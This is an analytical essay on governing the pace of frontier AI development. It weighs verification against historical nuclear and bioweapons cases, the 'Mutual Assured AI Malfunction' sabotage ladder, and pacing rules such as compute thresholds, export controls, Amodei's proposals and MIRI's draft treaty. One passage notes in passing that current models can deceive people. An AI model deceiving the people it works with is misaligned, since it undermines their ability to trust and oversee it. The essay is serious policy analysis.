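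Vaynman and Volpe place AI, like biotechnology, in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors probably won't be able to tell military AI from civilian AI without examining its inner workings, and states will refuse to allow that because the same technology will be part of so many other systems.

This judgement is about limits on military AI. Under a cap on all large training runs, inspectors wouldn't have to tell military models from civilian ones, but they would need to know whether a run was too large. That is still difficult when the same chips also serve customers. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places frontier computing between missiles and biotechnology, because a large cluster of chips is a visible industrial site but may be used for commercial, scientific and intelligence work at once.

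The difficulty of monitoring AI could change, as it did for rockets. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet civilian and military rockets used the same launch sites. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from civilian rockets, and the Americans stopped demanding inspections. AI may instead become harder to monitor, as better algorithms shrink the sites that large training runs need.

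### Years of delay and months of lead

The median delay in the table is six years, about ten times the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured for American models over Chinese ones. Even Natanz took two years to become public. If a covert AI project took as long to find, a leader that had paused development could easily be overtaken before anyone noticed.

However, nuclear programmes are also slow, so how close each one was to finishing is a more useful measure. When inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme, it was an estimated 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. If that estimate is right, 78 to 86 per cent of the time it needed had already passed. If a two-year AI project were found at the same stage, other governments would have about three and a half to five months left to act. For a single 100-day training run, they would have two or three weeks.

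Governments might find an AI project faster than they found these weapons programmes because they already watch the industry closely. But the United States accused Moonshot of using banned chips only after the company had released its model.

### What governments did next

In Iraq, inspectors destroyed the enrichment equipment and removed the six grams of plutonium that Iraq had secretly produced. They could do this because Iraq had accepted inspections anywhere in the country as a condition of the ceasefire. Iraqi officials still turned them away from several sites, and held one team in a Baghdad car park for days after it seized documents about bomb design. A country that hadn't just lost a war would be unlikely to accept such inspections.

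Israel stopped the Syrian reactor by bombing it. In Iran, exposure led to more than two decades of negotiations, sanctions, sabotage and temporary agreements. The United States bombed Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, nearly 23 years after Natanz became public. These measures delayed Iran's programme, but in the meantime Iran learned to enrich uranium to nearly weapons grade.

Pasechnik's defection had a slower effect. The American and British governments raised the matter privately with Soviet leaders, who denied having an offensive programme. Russia admitted to it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

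Sometimes governments know about a violation and do nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives the example of Germany, which broke the limits that the Treaty of Versailles placed on its armed forces after the First World War. The other parties knew but lacked the political will to enforce the treaty, so better monitoring wouldn't have helped.

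An attack can also make a programme more secret. In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor at Tuwaitha that the IAEA was monitoring. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that the attack had led them to start enriching uranium in secret. They had an obvious reason to blame Israel, and Davis and Kay say Iraq's original intentions remain unknown. But the programme that followed was much harder to find than the reactor.

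Inspectors can't be sure they have deleted every copy of a trained AI model, whereas they can destroy a magnet or remove plutonium. Daley writes that finding a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants continuous monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in stages, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

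### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One proposal relies on sabotage instead of inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers would disable a rival's bid for complete dominance through AI before it succeeded, because the rival could either dominate them or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. A government that expected this sabotage would have little reason to start such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

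They set out a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and collect information about its staff and sites.
2. Saboteurs secretly damage training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces destroy the data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

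Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be fairly easy. A data centre above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building the largest ones underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. They think governments could usually rely on cyberattacks instead of missiles.

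If they are right, the objection to regulation becomes weaker. A leader that slowed down could use sabotage to hold back a rival that didn't. Let S be the time that sabotage costs the rival. The rival then finishes first only if:

D > L + F + H + S

In the earlier example, a twelve-month delay put the rival ahead by two months. Sabotage that set the rival back by more than two months would keep the leader in front. Under a halt, however, the leader's delay, D, keeps growing, so the leader would have to sabotage the rival repeatedly.

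Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage under MAIM to make states more willing to accept inspections, since a government could protect its ordinary data centres by showing what they are used for. They don't present MAIM as a way to enforce a voluntary halt, which they consider unrealistic because armed forces want the capabilities a halt would forbid.

Sabotage can also undermine deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want every government to know that others are ready to attack, but the least provocative attacks work by looking like ordinary faults. A government that blames a failed training run on bad luck may lose a few months, but it has no reason to abandon the project.

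### Whether anyone would see the decisive moment

States can sabotage a dangerous project only if they know about it. AI Frontiers gives four reasons to doubt that they would know. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress if the important advance is a new algorithm. Progress may come too quickly for spies to report it. The work may be spread over many companies and sites. Spying to monitor a rival also looks much like spying to steal its research, so monitoring could make a conflict more likely.

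The essay's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which reportedly surprised senior American officials when it appeared in January 2025. Anyone could use DeepSeek's products and read its papers, so if officials missed its progress, they might also miss a breakthrough inside a secret laboratory. But surprise at one efficient model doesn't mean they would overlook a project large enough to threaten other states, especially one that needed months of training on a huge number of chips.

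Governments that acted on weaker evidence would be less likely to miss a forbidden project, but they would attack more innocent sites. Suppose that one of 100 large data centres contains such a project, and that intelligence agencies have a 90 per cent chance of recognising it. If they also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others, they will have about six suspects, of which about five will be innocent. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever forbidden projects are rare. AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which American officials might mistake for a race to superintelligence.

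Governments can miss a secret weapons programme or suspect one that doesn't exist, and they have made both mistakes about Iraq. Intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded the country over suspected weapons of mass destruction, and afterwards found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme.

AI Frontiers adds that each side may attack early for fear that the other will attack first. This is most likely if a small lead could quickly become permanent, which is also when the objection to regulation matters most. Slower AI development would give governments time to check their evidence and try less dangerous measures.

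### When monitoring becomes spying

Inspections could reduce these mistakes, but states may refuse them. An earlier article by Vaynman, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, explains that information collected to check an agreement can also help a rival in a war. An inspector who verifies that a military base has no forbidden weapons also learns where the base is. New monitoring technology makes agreement easier if states can use it from outside a rival's borders or can prove exactly what it collects. It can make agreement harder if it collects more than the agreement requires.

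Daley thinks AI could turn this into a cycle. Records of chip use might show how quickly a country could expand its computing power, or how a company organises its research. The country therefore shares less, so its rival is less certain that the country is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more access, and the first country worries more about spying. Better AI makes the cycle worse because it can extract more secrets from the same records.

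How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, neither number came from a scientific calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

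Daley suggests designing monitoring systems so that the inspected country can check what data the systems collect, and testing them jointly before negotiations begin. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work for nuclear tests, which would be far too long for AI. The agreement he uses as an example would only require countries to declare large training runs and allow monitoring of them. He accepts that a country expecting a permanent advantage from its lead would have little reason to join.

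### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg think even modest agreements with China would be a mistake. They argue that American companies would mostly obey because courts enforce treaties in the United States, while the Chinese government would make sure its own companies didn't. They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal document or help with a cyberattack, and switching between the two changes nothing an inspector could count.

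Biopreparat is good evidence for the first argument, since the Soviet Union signed a ban and then built an enormous programme to break it. But the ban had no inspection system. The record is better where the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia agreed on extensive verification. Baker examined three such nuclear treaties and found only one accusation of a serious secret violation, when the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile and then withdrew from the treaty. Dodge and Hochberg call Russia's record "extremely poor". America's response didn't make Russia comply.

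Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification works against rules on how people use AI, but less well against limits on training. It also fits poorly with their own proposal that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and access to cloud computing. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they can use much of the same information to check compliance with an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that smugglers and cloud customers already get around the controls. They also disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing these arguments and that they edited it.

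One advantage of export controls is that they don't need China's consent. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the main inputs could last five to ten years. A government could use that time to slow its own developers, but Dodge and Hochberg want it to go as fast as possible.

Baker is more hopeful about agreements. He argues that with enough preparation, verifying limits on large-scale training could become no harder than the nuclear verification states have already managed. The preparation would include secure ways to check chips and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could strengthen later. All the strongest nuclear systems replaced weaker ones, and only Iraq's near success persuaded governments to improve the IAEA's powers. If Shulman and Armstrong are right about how powerful a violator could become, governments might not be able to fix an AI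 agreement after it fails.

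## Rules that put less of a burden on those who comply

A government can reduce the disadvantage of obeying a rule by writing the rule differently. The follower finishes first if D > L + F + H, so the government can shorten the leader's delay (D) or increase the lead (L), the time the follower loses by having less to copy (F) or the time it loses by hiding (H). In the earlier example, the leader is seven months ahead, a rule delays it by twelve, and the follower loses three, so the follower finishes two months earlier. Each of the design choices below could reverse that result, but each can also fail.

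### Thresholds and deadlines

Most frontier laws apply only above a size threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP in California. The threshold doesn't change D for the leader, which is always above it. It exempts small developers, which carries little risk at first because a developer with few chips is usually far behind.

As algorithms improve, more capable models fall below the compute threshold. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take a third of that next year, and a developer could build it without testing or reporting anything. Anthropic has proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually using capability instead of compute, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These changes would close much of that gap, but a developer can calculate a run's compute in advance, whereas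 it can't measure a model's capabilities until training is under way.

A deadline for the regulator limits D. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to evaluate models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release the model without waiting for the evaluation. CAISI couldn't block a release even if it found a problem. Developers would know the longest possible delay, but an understaffed agency would hardly constrain them.

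The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so that is about $17 million for each, though CAISI has other work to do.

### Access to markets and chips

A country can apply a rule to every company that sells there, wherever the company is based, as the EU does. Let R be the time the follower loses by complying. The follower then finishes first only if:

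D > L + F + H + R

In the example, the leader would stay in front if the follower lost more than two months. A rule that delayed both by the same amount would never change who finished first.

A foreign company can avoid rules tied to market access by staying out of the regulated market, selling everywhere else and continuing to train. A state project with no customers has no sales to lose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a stronger incentive, access to the advanced chips needed for frontier training. Even a project without customers needs chips, but this incentive fails if its country can make or smuggle enough of them.

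### Promises that depend on other developers

A developer can promise to slow down as long as its competitors do the same. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails.

A conditional promise limits D to the time it takes to discover a breach. In the earlier example, a leader that stopped completely while its rival carried on would have to discover this and resume work within nine and a third months to stay ahead. That seems achievable if the rival is a company that releases products openly. But the secret weapons programmes described earlier took a median of six years to discover.

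Conditional promises are also easy to abandon. A developer that wants to resume development has a reason to accept weak evidence that a competitor has cheated, and the pause may then end for everyone. Outsiders with access to each company could check these accusations, and Amodei considers such access the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

### Security duties

A duty to protect model weights increases F, because followers can no longer copy a model by stealing it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress could make the companies fix this before they train more powerful models.

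Such a duty would also increase D, as OpenAI's move to more secure systems did in August. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead and that better security cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 20 per cent. Better security then saves the leader 2.1 months on average, so the duty helps to preserve the lead if it delays the leader by less than that. It would not stop rivals from using weights that companies publish or from distilling models on sale.

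### Export controls

Export controls increase the lead, L, by keeping chips from the follower, so a government can pair them with a domestic rule that uses up some of that lead. If the lead were twelve months instead of seven, the leader in the example would finish three months ahead. Twelve months is the low end of what Anthropic thinks possible by 2028. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills aimed at restraining China: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

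The main objection is that a country that can't buy chips has more reason to make them. The Chinese government already steers its companies towards Chinese designs. If the controls speed up China's own production, the American lead may grow for some years and then shrink faster than it would have without them. H could fall too, because chips made in China are harder for other governments to trace.

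China might want its own chips whatever the United States does, so the controls may explain only part of its effort to make them. If Western control of the main inputs lasts another five to ten years, as Dodge and Hochberg's sources estimate, export controls could protect a slowdown that began soon but not one that began in the late 2030s.

Withholding chips also conflicts with offering them as a reward for joining an agreement. Wiblin thinks stronger chip controls would improve America's position if it ever sought an AI treaty with China. This would work best if the United States were willing to relax the controls in return, but many supporters of the controls would oppose that.

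### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September proposal combines several of these ideas. In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. This step should add little to D. Anthropic committed to it immediately, and OpenAI promised to match it.

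Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. The writer Dave Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Mowshowitz adds that the companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

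The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. If that is right, Accenture has a strong reason to keep its client happy. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's own proposed framework would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would require a system for assigning them so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one.

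In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. If they all lose about the same amount of time, none falls behind the others. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that opponents could describe a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing protections for joint research only partly cover such an agreement.

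Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is more plausible for shared tests than for an agreement to develop more slowly. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the waiver request a "ruse". Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Whether cooperation on safety needs special protection was still unsettled on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to its contributors.

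A law would avoid much of this problem, because companies that obey the same law don't have to make a deal with each other. Amodei considers regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "passing laws can take time", so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime.

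The third step, in which democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones, is the only one designed to slow China's developers by agreement. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an essay by Amodei, argues that democracies can't govern such risks alone. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and an authority, outside any single coalition, that could restrict the most dangerous systems. According to Alberto, China's Global Times attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from AI governance.

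Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his proposal into five principles for American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes them:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
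4. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The first three would mostly require money and staff time, unless the government blocked a model. The last two could add much more to D, especially if meeting a threshold took years of safety research. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but expects companies to find ways around their purpose. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and treats another as its real policy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than Amodei and ban superintelligent AI.

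### The Institute for Progress's criteria

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for pacing AI that automates AI research. The Institute for Progress examined their case and found it uncertain but serious enough to justify preparation. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists five criteria that near-term measures should meet:

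1. They should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely.
4. They should not systematically put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They should not create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

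The fourth criterion is based on the main concern of people who object to regulation. Most of IFP's 23 recommendations meet this criterion by strengthening the US government or the US lead in AI instead of restricting American developers. These include tighter chip controls, protection against distillation, security guidelines for model weights and more electricity for data centres. Others prepare for a later agreement, for example by building a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify.

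The criterion would be harder to meet if the government decided to slow development. IFP proposes setting thresholds for dangerous automated research in advance. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers. A company that moved half of its research compute would fall back by about three months, based on IFP's conversion of compute into time. It could recover some of that time if the extra customers paid for more chips, but a rival not covered by the rule could keep all its chips on research.

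IFP doesn't think pacing has to make progress slower than it is now. If automation would otherwise make research ten times as fast, limiting it to five times would still be a large acceleration. But the leader could lose ground, depending on how much automation speeds up its rival.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement is much stricter, since it would halt progress towards superintelligence in every member country. If the United States and China both complied, the agreement would delay both, so the race between them would no longer be a reason to reject it.

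The danger would then come from members that cheated and from countries that hadn't joined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is for governments that want to prevent "anyone" from building superintelligence, so restraint by the members alone would not be enough. A country outside the coalition would probably start much further behind than China is now. It would also struggle to get chips if the coalition controlled their supply. But its disadvantage would shrink as long as the halt lasted and algorithms kept improving.

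A coalition could offer a non-member country access to current AI in return for joining, or refuse it chips if it stayed out. If the country started a dangerous project anyway, the members would have to choose between sabotage, force and letting it continue. The threat of force might deter a small country but would be very dangerous against one with nuclear weapons. A halt on these terms therefore needs either very wide membership or a coalition willing to act against non-members.

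MIRI's researchers describe many of their numerical thresholds as guesses that need further study. They also expect governments to divide the provisions among several agreements and negotiate the details separately, as countries did with inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiating the details separately is sensible for inspections, but a compute limit is central to whether the halt works. If the limit is too high, members could legally continue dangerous work, and if it is too low, inspectors would have to search for many more small sites.

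### Funding research instead

Governments could also pay for safety research without restricting anyone, much as McGinnis proposed in 2010. This does not increase D unless the research diverts people or chips from capability work. It can also make non-cooperating projects safer, since they may copy published safety methods that take few resources to use.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) calls heavy investment in research a partial solution and warns that the field could easily take decades to mature. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. Even if that takes several years longer than they expect, safety research that took decades would come too late. AI might speed up safety research as well, but developers would still have to wait for the results and apply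 them.

Karnofsky suggests that companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them. He worries that premature rules could be badly designed and hinder better practices. This is a good argument for rules that regulators can change easily, though his approach relies on companies to adopt practices that may slow them down.

Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He thinks the extra time is more valuable now because today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. On this view, funding research and slowing development work best together, and a pause without a research programme would waste much of the extra time.

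### Capture and misuse

Some critics think the companies would use any such system for their own benefit. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because established companies can afford to comply and start-ups can't. A size threshold partly meets this objection by exempting start-ups, but only until they grow large enough to compete. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was leading the race when he proposed slowing it.

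Regulatory capture could affect the race with China in two ways. If the leading companies wrote weak rules for themselves, the rules would barely slow them down but would do little for safety. If they wrote strict rules that kept out new competitors, the United States might lose a company that would have extended its lead.

Officials could also misuse the system by blocking the models of a company they disliked, and control over compute could give the government influence over much of the economy. IFP's fifth criterion addresses this risk. But IFP warns that if governments don't prepare, a frightened public may demand cruder measures after an accident, and it mentions a proposed ban on AI data centres. Avoiding regulation now might therefore lead to rules that are easier to misuse later.

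### What had been agreed by December 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
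- a board committee that receives the reports

The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders is voluntary. According to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, it doesn't establish a common auditor or specify how to test models. It also doesn't limit the pace of development, so it should delay the companies little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

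On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

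Washington and Beijing also made some progress. In May they agreed to start a dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. At a summit in September, they announced another round of talks for November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost the same except that the US calls the subject "super intelligence". It is unclear whether the November talks took place.

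The incident channel would not verify limits on training. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire of CFR thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Still, regular contact could make a later agreement easier to negotiate.

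In the United States, the November elections made legislation more likely. Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives would have to join them.

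Wiblin expects the widest support for protecting weights from theft, strengthening export controls and stopping chip smuggling. These measures would increase F and L, so members of Congress could support them whether they wanted to slow American development or to win the race.
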